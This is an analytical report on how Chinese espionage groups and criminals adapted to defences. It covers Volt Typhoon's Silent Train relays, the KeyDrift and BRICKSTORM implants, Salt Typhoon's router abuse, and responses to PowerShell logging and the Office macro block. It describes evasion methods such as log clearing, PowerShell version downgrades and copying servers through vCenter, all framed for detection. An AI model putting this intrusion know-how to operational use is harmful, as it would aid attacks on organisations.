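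From early 2025 the group partly moved away from its original short-lived relays, keeping some company systems in its chains for one to three months while still discarding the home routers. Clubic and TecnoAndroid's *Volt Typhoon usa Silent Train per nascondere attacchi zero day* both report this change but give no reason for it. A company server is probably harder to capture than a home router and more useful once captured, so discarding it after four hours would be wasteful, although keeping it gives its owner weeks to notice the intrusion.

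Help Net Security reports that Volt Typhoon reserved Silent Train for breaking in, stealing credentials, removing data and returning to victims, and did its reconnaissance through other infrastructure. Scanning thousands of addresses is noisy even when done carefully, and using separate infrastructure means that a defender who traces the scans doesn't find the relays used for the intrusion.

### Why the group attacked control planes

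The group also used Silent Train to attack control planes, the management systems an organization uses to configure many machines or network devices at once. In the intrusions that CISA described, Volt Typhoon had to move in steps from a firewall to the machines it wanted, and each step could leave a record that someone might notice.

An intruder who controls a management server can skip most of those moves, because the server already has a list of the machines it manages, a connection to each, and permission to change their settings or run programs on them. The machines normally take instructions from that server, so the source looks ordinary in their logs. Lumen's researchers found that the intruders had harvested credentials and used the products' own features to control machines and transfer files. Using a management product's features this way is living off the land under CISA's broad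 definition. In several cases the intruders had also erased or altered the logs.

Attackers who take fewer actions are less likely to be discovered, as calculated earlier, but they still have to reach their goal. Attacking the control plane can let them do so in only a few actions.

Getting in is the hard part. Lumen counts at least four confirmed campaigns in which the group used zero-days, and a likely fifth. The confirmed targets were N-able N-central, which manages computers remotely, and Versa Director, Cisco Catalyst SD-WAN and VeloCloud Orchestrator, which run software-defined wide-area networks (SD-WANs), the centrally configured networks that connect an organization's offices. The suspected target was Quest KACE, which also manages computers. Some of these products let a service provider manage its customers' networks. Clubic reports that in the Versa campaign the group planted a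 program that stole administrators' logins and opened a way to the customers of the companies it had broken into.

The Cisco flaw was in how SD-WAN components check one another's identity before they exchange instructions. It let an attacker add a component of their own, which the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) explains could then take trusted actions in the control plane. All the activity the Centre observed stayed within the SD-WAN components. This is consistent with the intruders not needing to move laterally, but it may also reflect where investigators looked.

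### KeyDrift

A group that Cisco Talos calls UAT-11473 also used the Cisco flaw to install custom malware. Talos' *Inside KeyDrift* (2026) describes a set of programs the group placed inside SD-WAN controllers belonging to organizations in satellite services, defense technology and policy research. One component inserts itself into the controller process that handles messages to and from the network's other devices. Another reads those messages after the controller has decrypted them and copies the keys that protect traffic between offices. Anyone who had those keys and could also capture the traffic could presumably read it.

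Malware usually contacts its operator's server at intervals, and defenders look for these calls, but KeyDrift receives its instructions within the SD-WAN's normal management traffic. According to IntelFusions' *Hackers planted key-stealing implant inside Cisco SD-WAN* (2026), Talos found no server addresses or calling schedule written into the KeyDrift samples. So although the attackers brought KeyDrift in from outside, it is probably harder to notice than many uses of built-in Windows tools. It suits a controller, which lacks the usual endpoint defenses and where a new program may attract less attention than it would on an office computer. But it still leaves traces, including the changes the attackers made to the controller's startup scripts. Now that Talos has published its analysis, defenders can also search for the known files with little risk of false alarms.

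KeyDrift is weaker evidence about Volt Typhoon than it may appear. Talos has high confidence that UAT-11473's infrastructure "overlaps considerably" with Silent Train but, as IntelFusions points out, does not say that they are the same group. Two teams could share relays, just as several groups may have shared the KV botnet. Help Net Security's *Threat actor leveraged Cisco SD-WAN zero-day since 2023 (CVE-2026-20127)* (2026) reports that Talos had attributed earlier use of the same flaw to a group it calls UAT-8616. Lumen describes a Cisco campaign that it attributes to Volt Typhoon. These may be three names for one group, or for two or three groups that attacked the same product.

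### Whether the takedown caused the change

Volt Typhoon did not start developing Silent Train, its stealthier new method, in response to the FBI's destruction of its botnet. Lumen saw consistent Silent Train activity in November 2023, a few weeks before the first warrant, and concludes that development had already begun. DiMolfetta (2026), in *China’s ‘Volt Typhoon’ quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown*, suggests the opposite order in the headline, and TecnoAndroid writes that the takedown partly prompted the creation of Silent Train.

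The takedown more plausibly explains the later growth of Silent Train. Lumen reports that Silent Train activity rose after a second disruption of the KV botnet, which Clubic places in late January 2024. The Justice Department made the operation public at that time, and attempts to rebuild the KV cluster had failed. Some of the rise might have happened anyway, because a new system would normally grow as its builders improved it, and Lumen may have become better at recognizing it. The timing is still consistent with the group losing one of its two methods and relying more on the other.

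The struggle to recover the botnet in December supports this reading. Volt Typhoon would have had little reason to spend nearly twenty hours openly recapturing the KV cluster if it had been ready to abandon it. However, Lumen never established that the botnet's operators and the hackers who used it were the same people. A separate team may have been defending a botnet it supplied to hackers who were already moving elsewhere.

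The cause of the change is harder to determine. The May 2023 publications came about six months before Silent Train appeared, early enough to have prompted it. That would fit Secureworks' view that Chinese groups were becoming more secretive because they feared exposure. However, Horka's *Lilac Typhoon Aboard the Indigo Train* describes a similar move by another Chinese group, from an array of hijacked modems and routers to chained relays without malware. Both groups may have learned from the same takedowns, used the same supplier or reached the same conclusion about the weaknesses of botnets. The control-plane attacks may also predate the takedown, since Talos traced exploitation of the Cisco flaw back to 2023, although it did not attribute that activity to Volt Typhoon.

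The evidence best supports the view that the takedown accelerated a change already under way. This is displacement, but it does not show that the group would have kept using noisier methods if the FBI had left the botnet alone.

### What the quieter method cost

Zero-days are probably the most expensive part. An attacker has to find or buy each one and can lose it when an investigator notices how it works. This happened repeatedly after Lumen's warnings to victims led to investigations that uncovered the zero-days. But a flaw can also go undiscovered for years. Attackers had been using the Cisco flaw since 2023, and Cisco did not announce it until February 2026. Even an expensive flaw may be worth its price if attackers can use it for that long against many victims.

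The relays also took work. Horka told Kapko that the group worked hard to make its operations difficult to discover and trace, before any effort spent on the victims themselves. The operators had to learn how to capture and clean more than 27 classes of device. They gave particular models fixed roles, using Brazilian-made Intelbras modems as foreign relays and Netgear Orbi routers as American exits. After that, each chain took little work, as the two-minute assembly time shows. Most of the labor therefore seems to have gone into preparation, which a state can sustain more easily than an ordinary criminal gang.

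Each session usually targeted between one and five victims, and often only one, but Lumen notified hundreds of victims over three years. Horka says the group assembled chains every day, and even one session a day comes to about a thousand sessions over three years. A session that captures a service provider's management server may also open many other networks. It is unclear whether the group was reaching fewer victims per session than before, because Lumen's reports on the KV botnet give no equivalent figure. The new method limited how many organizations the group could attack at once, which matters less to a group preparing for a distant crisis than to one that wants to finish quickly.

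Volt Typhoon's habits remained visible to an outside observer. Horka told McLaughlin (2026), in *A breakthrough for the group on the trail of Chinese hackers*, that following the group often felt like "a wild goose chase", but that his team found a repeating network pattern and wrote a signature to detect it. He did not say what the pattern was. Deleting files from a router hides little from the company that carried the traffic, because the operators cannot reach that company's records. Building a new chain for each session also means breaking into more devices, and every break-in sends traffic across somebody's network. The group therefore became harder for its victims to notice but gave a large carrier many more examples of the same routine.

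Few defenders can see as much network traffic as Lumen, however, and Horka cautions that even Lumen's observations are not "a complete census" of the group's activity. Its count would miss intrusions that used another kind of relay or did not cross a network Lumen could observe.

### Was Volt Typhoon beaten?

The FBI and Lumen disabled the KV cluster within about two months, and the operators tried and failed to revive it. Lumen's warnings also gave many victims the chance to remove the intruders, and the group lost at least four zero-days. Accounts of the campaign that omit these losses make the group look more resilient than it was.

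Volt Typhoon kept attacking water, energy, transport and communications organizations, the same kinds of target that had worried American agencies in 2024. The Vanguard USA (2026), relaying DiMolfetta's article, reports that Energy Department facilities had been targets during the past year and that several utilities had dealt with problems related to Volt Typhoon. This comes from two anonymous people, and "problems" could mean anything from an attempted login to a long intrusion. The account makes it hard to believe that the campaign ended with the botnet, but it does not show that the group still has access to control systems.

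Accounts differ on whether Silent Train was shut down. Clubic writes of the period before its "neutralisation", which implies that it was. Lumen says only that it tracked and "quietly disrupted" the framework, and Horka told Kapko that there "isn't one network to take down". Horka's description is more convincing. The FBI could clean the KV routers because they all ran the same malware and depended on a few servers. Cleaning the devices in a Silent Train chain achieves little if the operators have already left them and can capture others in two minutes. To stop the method, defenders would have to close the management pages that make these devices easy to capture, and most of the owners don't know that anyone else is using their devices.

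## PowerShell logging and blocked Office macros: what attackers used instead

The FBI's takedown hit one operation's equipment, whereas a change to Windows or Office affects everyone who attacks through the changed feature. More attackers then have to react, and more companies can count what they do. From 2015, Microsoft made PowerShell, Windows' scripting tool, record much more of what it runs, making attacks easier to see. In 2022, it blocked macros, the small programs inside Office documents, in files from the internet, stopping a common attack from working.

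### What PowerShell offered an intruder

Administrators can write a short PowerShell script to change a setting on one computer or on thousands. *Managing PowerShell in a modern corporate environment* (Hardcastle, 2017) described PowerShell as attackers' preferred tool once they were inside a network, because it comes with Windows, is easy to write and is well documented. It can also run code in memory without leaving a file.

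Before 2015, PowerShell left few useful records. Antivirus products mostly examined files, and an intruder could easily disguise a script by scrambling its text and adding a few lines to unscramble it when it ran. PowerShell could keep a transcript of a session, but Microsoft's *Advances in Scripting Security and Protection in Windows 10 and PowerShell v5* (2015) acknowledges that transcription worked only when someone was typing in the console and that an intruder could easily disable it.

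PowerShell 5 dealt with disguised scripts through script block logging, which records each script block, the basic unit of code that PowerShell executes. PowerShell must remove every layer of disguise before it can run the code inside, so the log also captures the undisguised code. Microsoft's *PowerShell ♥ the Blue Team* (2015) demonstrates this with a scrambled script that produces four log entries. The first three show the unscrambling, and the fourth shows the plain command.

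Windows 10 also introduced the Antimalware Scan Interface (AMSI). PowerShell uses it to pass scripts to the installed antivirus product, which can then block them. This includes commands typed at the keyboard and code that PowerShell has just unscrambled.

Organizations have to turn on full PowerShell logging themselves. Microsoft observed that most companies realize too late that they need it, so by default PowerShell logs only scripts that contain terms common in malicious ones. Six years later, Ongun and colleagues wrote that most organizations still did not enable the PowerShell logging that would help them detect attacks.

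### Older versions, disguises and other tools

The simplest way to avoid the new logging was to run an old version of PowerShell. Windows kept PowerShell 2.0 alongside its successors for programs that depended on it, and users could start it by specifying the version number. Microsoft's *PowerShell Security at Enterprise Customers* warns that some attacks target version 2 because it has no logging, which is a slight overstatement. Red Canary's *PowerShell*, a guide from a company that monitors its customers' systems for intruders, notes that Windows has recorded each start of PowerShell since version 2, along with the command that started it. This record could show that someone had requested the old version, but not everything they did with it afterwards.

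A request for version 2 would stand out on a network where nothing else used it, but on many networks other software did. When Microsoft deprecated the old version in August 2017, warning users that it might later be removed, Aiello (2017), in *Windows PowerShell 2.0 Deprecation*, acknowledged that its use was "still prevalent". Some of Microsoft's own products relied on it, including versions of Exchange and SQL Server. According to *PowerShell 2.0 removal from Windows* (Microsoft, 2025), removal was scheduled for August 2025 in Windows 11 version 24H2 and September in Windows Server 2025. On those systems, a script that asks for version 2 normally runs in version 5.1 instead, where the newer logging and scanning apply. An intruder with administrator rights could reinstall the old version from a package that Microsoft offers as a last resort, but that is an extra, unusual step. The method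 was therefore probably stealthier, and it stayed available for about ten years because legitimate software also needed it.

Other attackers kept the new version and tried to disable its scanner, AMSI. Red Canary sees many scripts that attempt this, and a successful attempt can also stop the recording of code that PowerShell runs in memory. But the script has to pass through AMSI before it can disable it, so the attempt is usually recorded. Defenders can also search for heavily disguised scripts by their unusual punctuation. Encoded commands are a weaker sign of an attack, since many administrators and commercial products use them routinely. These responses therefore tend to be easier to detect than a plain script, if defenders are looking for them.

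Attackers could also switch to a different built-in tool. Ongun and colleagues list Windows tools for background downloads, software installation and building programs, all of which attackers have used to fetch or run malicious code. Defenders can detect malicious use of these tools too. The researchers' detector, which reads a single command together with the one that launched it, scored 96% on F1, which combines the share of hostile commands caught with the share of alerts that are correct. That score comes from samples labeled by analysts, and the base-rate problem would lower it on a working network.

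Some evidence suggests that attackers use a wide range of such tools. IT-Online reports that the security company Sophos found 187 different Microsoft tools misused across nearly 200 investigations in the first half of 2024, and that such misuse had risen 51% compared with 2023. But the figures do not follow particular attackers over time, so they would look much the same if attackers had kept using PowerShell and added other tools.

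Microsoft has since withdrawn one of the alternatives, WMIC, a command-line tool for Windows Management Instrumentation (WMI), the part of Windows that programs use to query and control a computer. Malware has used WMIC to delete backup copies of files and uninstall security software, according to SC Media's *Microsoft removes WMIC tool from Windows 11*. Microsoft's *Windows Management Instrumentation Command-line (WMIC) removal from Windows* (2025, since updated) dates the first deprecation to 2016. Microsoft disabled the tool by default in 2024 and removed it from supported versions of Windows 11 in August 2026. The removal does not cover Windows Server, so it does not affect domain controllers.

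Removing the WMIC command-line tool leaves WMI in place, and Microsoft tells administrators to use it through PowerShell. Intruders can do the same, so they lose very little capability. The main benefit of the removal may be that it pushes both administrators and intruders toward a tool that keeps better records. Microsoft's *Defending Against PowerShell Attacks* (2017) calls PowerShell the most "security-transparent" shell or programming language available. Microsoft makes PowerShell, but the logging features give the claim some support.

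### How common PowerShell abuse still is

Attackers kept using PowerShell. Red Canary has ranked it among the four most common techniques in every annual report since 2019. In the company's 2025 data it ranked second, with 1,054 threats affecting 19.6% of customers. Huntress (2026), another security vendor, linked four groups to over half of all ransomware incidents and listed PowerShell scripts that download further code as part of their common method. Sophos (2026) examined 661 cases from the year to October 2025 and found that attackers had made few changes to their specific tools and methods.

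It is hard to tell from this whether logging reduced the abuse, because Red Canary's series began four years after the logging arrived. Better logs also turn more PowerShell abuse into detections, while misuse of a poorly logged tool may never enter the ranking. Red Canary's *2026 Threat Detection Report* (2026) also has an opposite bias, because it covers only threats that customers' other defenses failed to prevent and so omits any script that antivirus software blocked through AMSI.

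Still, PowerShell would hardly rank second if logging had made it too dangerous to use. Most likely, many victims do not collect the logs or do not read them soon enough. A criminal who attacks many organizations can accept being caught by the few that check their logs in time. An intruder who wants to stay in one network for years has more reason to avoid a tool that records every script, but counts dominated by ordinary crime would not show whether such intruders had moved away from PowerShell.

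### The macro block and Proofpoint's counts

Office macros automate chores such as filling in a spreadsheet. Criminals used to email documents containing malicious macros and persuade recipients to click the button that let the macros run. The macros typically downloaded malware. This is not strictly living off the land, because the attacker supplies the macro, but it is still a useful test of hardening because Microsoft changed the default setting and attackers could no longer count on victims being able to turn macros on with a click.

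Microsoft announced in October 2021 that it would disable XL4 macros, an old type specific to Excel. In February 2022 it said it would also block VBA macros, the more common type, in files from the internet. Windows recognizes these files by the Mark of the Web, a label it adds when someone downloads them. Microsoft had fully implemented the decision by July 2022, according to CyberScoop's *Cybercriminals have adapted since Microsoft's decision to block macros* (2023).

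*How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* (2022), by the email security company Proofpoint, reports that attackers' use of macro-enabled attachments fell by about 66% between October 2021 and June 2022. Over the same months, campaigns using Windows shortcut files or container files, such as ISO disk images and RAR archives, rose by nearly 175%. Those using shortcut files rose by 1,675%.

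The monthly numbers behind these percentages are small, so one busy group can noticeably change them. Proofpoint counted just under 70 VBA campaigns in October 2021 and slightly more than 21 in June 2022 (Dataconomy, 2022). XL4 macro use jumped in March 2022, probably because the group that distributes the Emotet malware ran more campaigns, and Emotet activity dropped again in April.

Longer comparisons make it unlikely that the fall was an accident of timing. Cybersecurity Dive reports that Proofpoint saw almost 700 VBA campaigns in 2021, or about 58 a month, so October was not a very unusual starting point. Proofpoint's *Crime Finds a Way* (2023) found that campaigns with either kind of macro fell by nearly 66% in all of 2022 and had almost disappeared by early 2023. The earlier 66% figure covers a different period, so the match seems to be a coincidence. IBM, which counted emails instead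 of campaigns, saw 93% fewer emails with VBA macros in 2023 than in 2022.

Much of the decline came before Microsoft had finished introducing the block, so attackers were probably responding to the announcements as well as to the block itself. Proofpoint describes it the same way. Announcing the change months in advance let attackers test alternatives while companies prepared.

Proofpoint counts campaigns that its researchers have analyzed by hand. These counts measure what attackers tried by email, not how many people they infected, which defenders would most like to know. They also leave out attacks by other routes. Some of the early decline may have been repackaging. An attacker could put a macro document inside an ISO file, which would carry the internet label while the document inside would not. The recipient still had to enable the macro, as before the block.

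### A succession of replacements

No single technique replaced macros. The dates below come mainly from CyberScoop's account of Proofpoint's later research and from CrowdStrike's *QakBot eCrime Campaign Leverages Microsoft OneNote Attachments*.

| Replacement | How it avoided the block | When it rose | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO files | The document or program inside did not carry the internet label | October 2021 to June 2022 | Declined after Microsoft fixed part of the problem in November 2022 |
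| Windows shortcut files | Opening the shortcut could start a program without a macro | From February 2022 | Peaked in June and September 2022 |
| HTML smuggling | An attached web page concealed an encoded malicious file | June to October 2022 | Returned in February 2023 |
| PDF files | The block applied only to Office macros | From December 2022 | One group was testing encrypted PDFs by April 2023 |
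| OneNote files | The note contained a script or program instead of a macro | From January 2023 | IBM describes these campaigns as short-lived |

Some replacements were harder to detect at first. VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus products, found that those products were initially unprepared for malicious OneNote files. Over a longer period, several of the new file types were probably easier to detect than macro documents. Companies exchange Word and Excel files all day, so an email filter cannot treat each one as suspicious. Few employees ever need to receive a disk image or a shortcut by email, so blocking those files inconveniences almost nobody. PDFs are an exception among the replacements because companies routinely exchange them too.

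The new methods also took attackers more work. TA570, a group that had relied almost exclusively on macros, tried as many as six attack sequences in one month. Selena Larson, who wrote Proofpoint's 2023 study, said in Dark Reading's *How Cybercriminals Adapted to Microsoft Blocking Macros by Default* (2023) that attackers were "throwing spaghetti at the wall to see what sticks". Some groups had less of this work to do because, as Proofpoint's *Crime Finds a Way* observes, they often adopted a new technique within weeks or months of the first group to use it.

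More recent attacks may have become quieter again. Red Canary describes "paste-and-run" campaigns, in which a web page tricks visitors into running malicious code themselves. Red Canary's *Intelligence Insights February 2026* (2026) gives the example of a fake CAPTCHA. There is no attachment for an email filter to block. The code often installs a genuine remote-management program, and Red Canary calls misuse of these programs tricky to detect. Such misuse is harder to recognize than a macro that downloads malware, but too much changed between 2022 and 2025 to attribute any shift to the macro block alone.

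### Attackers who adapted and attackers who may have stopped

Proofpoint tracks individual groups, so it can show that some of the change was displacement, with the same attackers switching methods. The clearest example is TA570, which moved from macros to other methods. At least 10 tracked groups started using shortcut files from February 2022 onward, and more than half of the 15 that used ISO files began after January. Emotet's operators also tried new file types and sent over 25 million messages in 2022, but Proofpoint (2023) saw "signs of lethargy" in how they adapted.

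If a small gang that knew only how to use macros gave up, its campaigns would disappear from the count. They would also disappear if the gang switched to malicious advertisements, as CrowdStrike saw other criminals do when the use of ISO files declined, or began buying stolen passwords. Proofpoint says some of the more sophisticated groups had the time and resources to keep experimenting. Weaker groups may well have dropped out, but the data cannot show how many did.

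A selection effect is therefore possible. If the block drove out the least capable criminals, those who remained would look more inventive on average even if none of them had improved. The percentages also do not show whether email attacks became rarer overall, because a 175% rise from a low base can be smaller than a 66% fall from a high one.

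## Espionage groups move to devices that cannot run endpoint defenses

When Microsoft blocked macros, attackers looked for other ways onto the same office computers. EDR software is harder to get around because it records what programs do regardless of how they arrived, but it protects only the machines it is installed on. Some Chinese espionage groups now do much of their work on devices that cannot run it, such as firewalls, routers and the servers that host virtual machines. If EDR drove them there, this is a major example of hardening making intruders stealthier.

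Most of the evidence comes from two campaigns. In the BRICKSTORM intrusions, the attackers installed custom malware on network appliances and stayed for more than a year on average. In the Salt Typhoon intrusions, they spied on telecommunications carriers, largely by using features built into the carriers' routers.

### Why EDR does not cover these devices

Customers can add EDR to an ordinary operating system such as Windows, but a firewall or router usually comes with software the manufacturer chose and no supported way to add more. Kutscher (2026) writes in *M-Trends 2026*, the annual report of Google's incident-response company Mandiant, that these devices have very little storage and cannot support the usual security tools. With so little storage, they cannot keep long logs, and investigators have few files to examine after a break-in. Some malware on these devices also runs only in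 memory. Pat Opet, the security chief of the bank JPMorganChase, called edge devices "opaque" in a 2026 speech quoted by Eclypsium, a company that sells protection for them.

Virtualization hosts have a different blind spot. Each host is a physical server that runs many virtual machines, which behave like separate computers with their own operating systems. A company can install EDR on every virtual Windows server and still have none on the host. In VMware's widely used products, the host software is called ESXi, and a management server called vCenter controls the hosts. vCenter is a control plane, like the products that Volt Typhoon attacked through Silent Train. Anyone who controls vCenter can copy a virtual machine without logging in to that machine.

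Organizations monitor devices that cannot run EDR less than they could. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025), Mandiant's account of the campaign, reports that appliances are often missing from inventories, from the security team's monitoring and from the central log store. Yet many appliances can send their logs to another machine, and a network sensor can record their traffic.

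### BRICKSTORM

BRICKSTORM is a backdoor, a program that gives an intruder lasting remote access. SecurityWeek reports that UNC5221, a Chinese group, used it in a 2023 attack on MITRE. Since March 2025, Mandiant has investigated BRICKSTORM intrusions at American law firms, software providers, outsourcing companies and technology companies. It attributes them to UNC5221 and closely related groups.

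The intruders often began on a network appliance, where their malware probably captured administrators' logins. They used these valid accounts to reach vCenter, switched on its remote-login service and installed BRICKSTORM there too. In one case they created a new account for the installation and deleted it afterwards. On another vCenter server they inserted code that could read usernames and passwords as people logged in. They made this change in memory, which avoided the steps normally needed, editing a settings file and restarting the program. They usually worked through one infected appliance and kept at least two others in reserve.

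In at least two intrusions, the intruders used vCenter to copy important Windows servers, including domain controllers, so they could read the directory database from the copied disk. The servers probably had security software, but it never ran on the copies because the intruders never switched them on. In one log that Yoder and colleagues published, the intruder deleted the copy of a domain controller 28 minutes after starting to make it. Volt Typhoon stole the same kind of database by running commands on the live server, which could leave records there. Copying the whole machine leaves most of the evidence in vCenter's log, which fewer people read.

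After one victim began investigating, the intruders installed a new version of BRICKSTORM on an internal vCenter server. A timer kept it from contacting its operators until a date months later, when the investigators might have left. This is unusually direct evidence that a defender's action made an intruder quieter, because it concerns the same group in the same network before and after. However, it is a single sample, found by Mandiant. The KV botnet's operators reacted to the FBI's takedown in the opposite way, making noisy attempts for days to recapture their routers. They had already lost most of their access, while BRICKSTORM's operators still had some to protect.

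### What 90 days of logs leave out

Yoder and colleagues put the average dwell time of the BRICKSTORM intrusions at 393 days. According to Kutscher, organizations commonly keep logs for 90 days. If investigators arrive 393 days after a break-in, logs kept for 90 days won't cover the break-in or roughly the first ten months of the intrusion.

The investigators then cannot tell which device the intruder came through, so they cannot be sure they have closed the route. They also cannot list everything the intruder took before October. Mandiant established that the attackers had used a zero-day in at least one case. In others, it found signs that the attackers had worked from edge appliances early on, but could not prove how they had broken into those appliances. The group also had scripts that removed traces of its entry, so investigators could not have answered every question even with longer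 logs.

Missing logs make the 393-day figure uncertain as well. Investigators can date an intrusion only from the earliest surviving trace, so some victims may have had intruders for longer than Mandiant could show. But a few very long intrusions can raise an average, and victims who hire Mandiant are not a random sample. The figure is good evidence that these intruders often stayed for a long time, but a poor estimate of the length of a typical edge-device intrusion.

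In several cases, investigators found BRICKSTORM only in old backups because the intruders had already removed it from the system. Several of Mandiant's customers discovered their intrusions by scanning backups. An intruder who controls an appliance can delete files from it but may have no access to its earlier backups. A victim that kept no old backups might never learn of such an intrusion, so there were probably more intrusions than the published cases show.

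### Salt Typhoon

Salt Typhoon is one of several industry names for Chinese espionage against telecommunications carriers and other networks. The main official account is *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide to Feed Global Espionage* (2025), which NSA wrote with CISA, the FBI and partners from twelve other countries. It draws on investigations up to July 2025 (CISA, 2025). The agencies avoid the name Salt Typhoon because the activity they describe only partly matches what security companies mean by it.

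The campaign had been running since at least 2021, though the intruders may have been inside individual carriers for much less time. It targeted more than 200 American companies and 80 countries, according to SiliconANGLE's *FBI and allies warn Salt Typhoon cyber campaign has targeted 200 US* (2025). The agencies say the stolen data could let Chinese intelligence services track their targets' communications and movements around the world.

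The agencies had seen the group use only publicly known flaws and other avoidable weaknesses, not zero-days. One of the flaws, in Cisco equipment, dates from 2018. The group also got into devices where both the username and the password were "cisco".

Once on a router, the group used packet capture, a built-in feature that saves copies of passing traffic so that engineers can diagnose faults. They were probably looking mainly for the messages that network equipment sends to a central server to check administrators' logins. These messages are encrypted, but at least one router stored the key in an easily reversible form. Anyone with the key and the captured traffic could decrypt the logins elsewhere and use them on other routers. In some intrusions, the group instead configured a router to send login checks to a server they controlled. They also used traffic mirroring, another built-in feature,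 which sends a live copy of traffic to a second destination.

Some Cisco devices contain a small, separate Linux environment where engineers can run their own scripts. The intruders ran tools and stored captured data there because few organizations monitor it closely, and they could delete the whole environment afterward. They sent stolen data out through encrypted tunnels and over the direct links between carriers, where heavy ordinary traffic helped hide it. They also cleared logs or turned logging off.

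Most of this is living off the land, on routers instead of Windows computers, but the group also brought in custom file-transfer programs and an open-source tool for relaying its connections.

Anyone who checked could notice the intruders. They often attacked many exposed devices at once, and they used the same capture file names and similar port numbers across victims. In the case study from NSA and its partners, the intruders captured login traffic, but defenders stopped them before they could do more on that network. The group seems to have worried about discovery, because it often broke into mail servers or administrators' accounts to see whether anyone had found it. The agencies therefore advise victims to learn the full extent of an intrusion and then remove every foothold at once. They warn that a partial response may lead the intruders to hide better, both in that network and in others.

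### Quiet methods and unwatched machines

An intruder can go unnoticed because their actions look like an administrator's, or because nobody is monitoring the machine they are on. Volt Typhoon benefited from both. BRICKSTORM was custom malware that no administrator had reason to install, so it depended mainly on the lack of monitoring. The appliances it ran on had no software that would raise an alert. On a Windows server with EDR, an unfamiliar program that kept an outside connection open and relayed traffic through it would have had a fair chance of being flagged.

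The absence of malware is therefore a poor measure of stealth. A count of "malware-free" intrusions would leave out those that used BRICKSTORM, which went undetected for more than a year on average. It might also leave out Salt Typhoon's intrusions, because the group imported a few programs. But it would include a criminal who logged in with a stolen password and was locked out within the hour.

When intruders behave like administrators, more logging mostly produces more ambiguous records, and the base-rate problem limits their usefulness. An unwatched appliance is easier to monitor because its normal behavior is so limited. Yoder and colleagues point out that an appliance's management address should contact the internet for little besides updates and crash reports, and that appliances should rarely log in to Windows machines. NSA and its partners say that administrators do not normally log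 in from one router to another. Legitimate events of these kinds are rare, so even a simple detection rule produces few false alarms.

Some organizations have already found intruders by searching their networks. John Hultquist, the chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, predicted in The Stack's *SaaS firms urged to threat hunt for BRICKSTORM* that many more would search and find that the group had been there for some time. His employer sells such searches, but his prediction fits the cases discovered through backups.

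BRICKSTORM's operators took care to make searching harder. Mandiant never saw them use the same malware file or control address at two victims, so a list of addresses from one investigation was little help in the next. Volt Typhoon, by contrast, had reused an encryption key, which led Microsoft from one victim to others. But BRICKSTORM's operators kept the core of their program the same, and Mandiant wrote rules that match distinctive pieces of its code even when the rest of the file changes. These rules have been the most effective way to find BRICKSTORM on appliances.

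### How often attackers exploit edge devices

Google counted 90 zero-days that attackers are known to have used in 2025 (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, *Look What You Made Us Patch*, 2026). Of these, 43 were in business products, the highest number and share so far, and 21 of the 43 were in security and networking products. Just over half of the zero-days that Google attributed to state espionage groups were in edge devices and security appliances. Google linked at least ten zero-days to Chinese espionage groups, twice as many as in 2024 but fewer than the twelve in 2023, so the number has not risen steadily.

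These are counts of flaws, and attackers can use a single flaw to break into thousands of networks. The counts also include only the flaws that someone caught attackers using. Google found 14 zero-days in edge devices in 2025 but thinks the real number was higher, because detection on these devices is poor.

Verizon's *2026 DBIR* (2026), an annual study of data breaches collected from many organizations, counts victims instead. Network devices such as routers and firewalls were involved in 5% of breaches in which the type of machine was known, up from 1.5% a year earlier. The previous edition gave the earlier figure as 0.3%, but that number is not comparable because Verizon has since changed how it classifies remote-access equipment. The roughly threefold rise may partly reflect better collection, because Verizon also began gathering more data in bulk on large espionage and extortion campaigns.

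The previous edition of Verizon's report used a different measure, the share of edge devices and VPNs among the targets when attackers exploited software flaws. That share rose from 3% to 22% in a year, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

| What was counted | Earlier figure | Later figure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-days in business products (Charrier and colleagues) | 36 of 78 in 2024 | 43 of 90 in 2025 | Omits flaws nobody caught attackers using |
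| Breaches involving network devices (Verizon) | 1.5% in the 2025 edition, as recalculated | 5% in the 2026 edition | Changes in how the data were collected |
| Edge devices and VPNs among targets of exploited flaws (ASIS International) | 3% in the 2024 edition | 22% in the 2025 edition | Says nothing about what attackers did afterwards |

All three measures rose, so a real increase is likely, but its size depends heavily on the measure. None of them was designed to show why attackers chose these devices. Criminals also caused most of the breaches in Verizon's data, while state-affiliated attackers caused only about 15%.

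### Did EDR cause the move?

Mandiant's investigators believe the intruders choose these devices deliberately. Yoder and colleagues describe a preference for appliances that do not support EDR, and Kutscher says the same of two groups, one of them UNC5807, whose activity overlaps with Salt Typhoon's. Mandiant knows these intrusions better than almost anyone, but it is inferring a motive from behavior. Even if the intruders do prefer devices without EDR, that would not show that EDR made them move there.

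The details of BRICKSTORM support Mandiant's reading. There is evidence of a Windows version of the malware, but Mandiant has not found it in any investigation, so the intruders seem to have had a tool for Windows machines and kept it off them. They also copied servers and left the copies switched off. This avoided the security software, but it also got around the lock on the directory database.

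The same intruders still logged in to Windows desktops and servers from infected appliances, sometimes through remote desktop, and EDR can record such logins. They seem to have accepted some exposure on protected machines while keeping their malware, which had to survive for months, on unprotected ones.

Edge devices would attract attackers even if EDR did not exist. They have to be reachable from the internet, they often hold powerful credentials, and a great deal of traffic passes through them. Many also have elementary flaws. Charrier and colleagues give the lack of EDR as a reason edge devices make an "ideal attack surface", but they also found that security and networking products commonly failed to check incoming data or users' permissions. Various kinds of attacker get in through these devices, including some who have no need to stay hidden for a year.

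Slow patching only partly explains why espionage groups target edge devices. ASIS International reports that organizations fully fixed about 54% of the edge-device flaws in Verizon's 2025 report, with a median time of 32 days. For CISA's whole list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit, Verizon reports 38% in the same edition and 26% in the next. If the figures are comparable, organizations fixed a larger share of edge-device flaws than of the flaws on CISA's list. But anyone on the internet can attack an edge device during those 32 days, while many other flaws are useful only to someone already inside the network. Faster patching would not have stopped every attack, since Kutscher estimates that exploitation now begins on average seven days before a patch comes out.

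Salt Typhoon fits the EDR explanation least well, because a spy who wants to read a carrier's traffic needs access to the routers that handle it. Kutscher notes that packet capture on these devices lets intruders collect data and passwords without moving to workstations or servers. The group would probably have wanted the routers even if every carrier had left its office computers unprotected. The lack of monitoring helped the group stay on the routers, but it need not have influenced the decision to target them.

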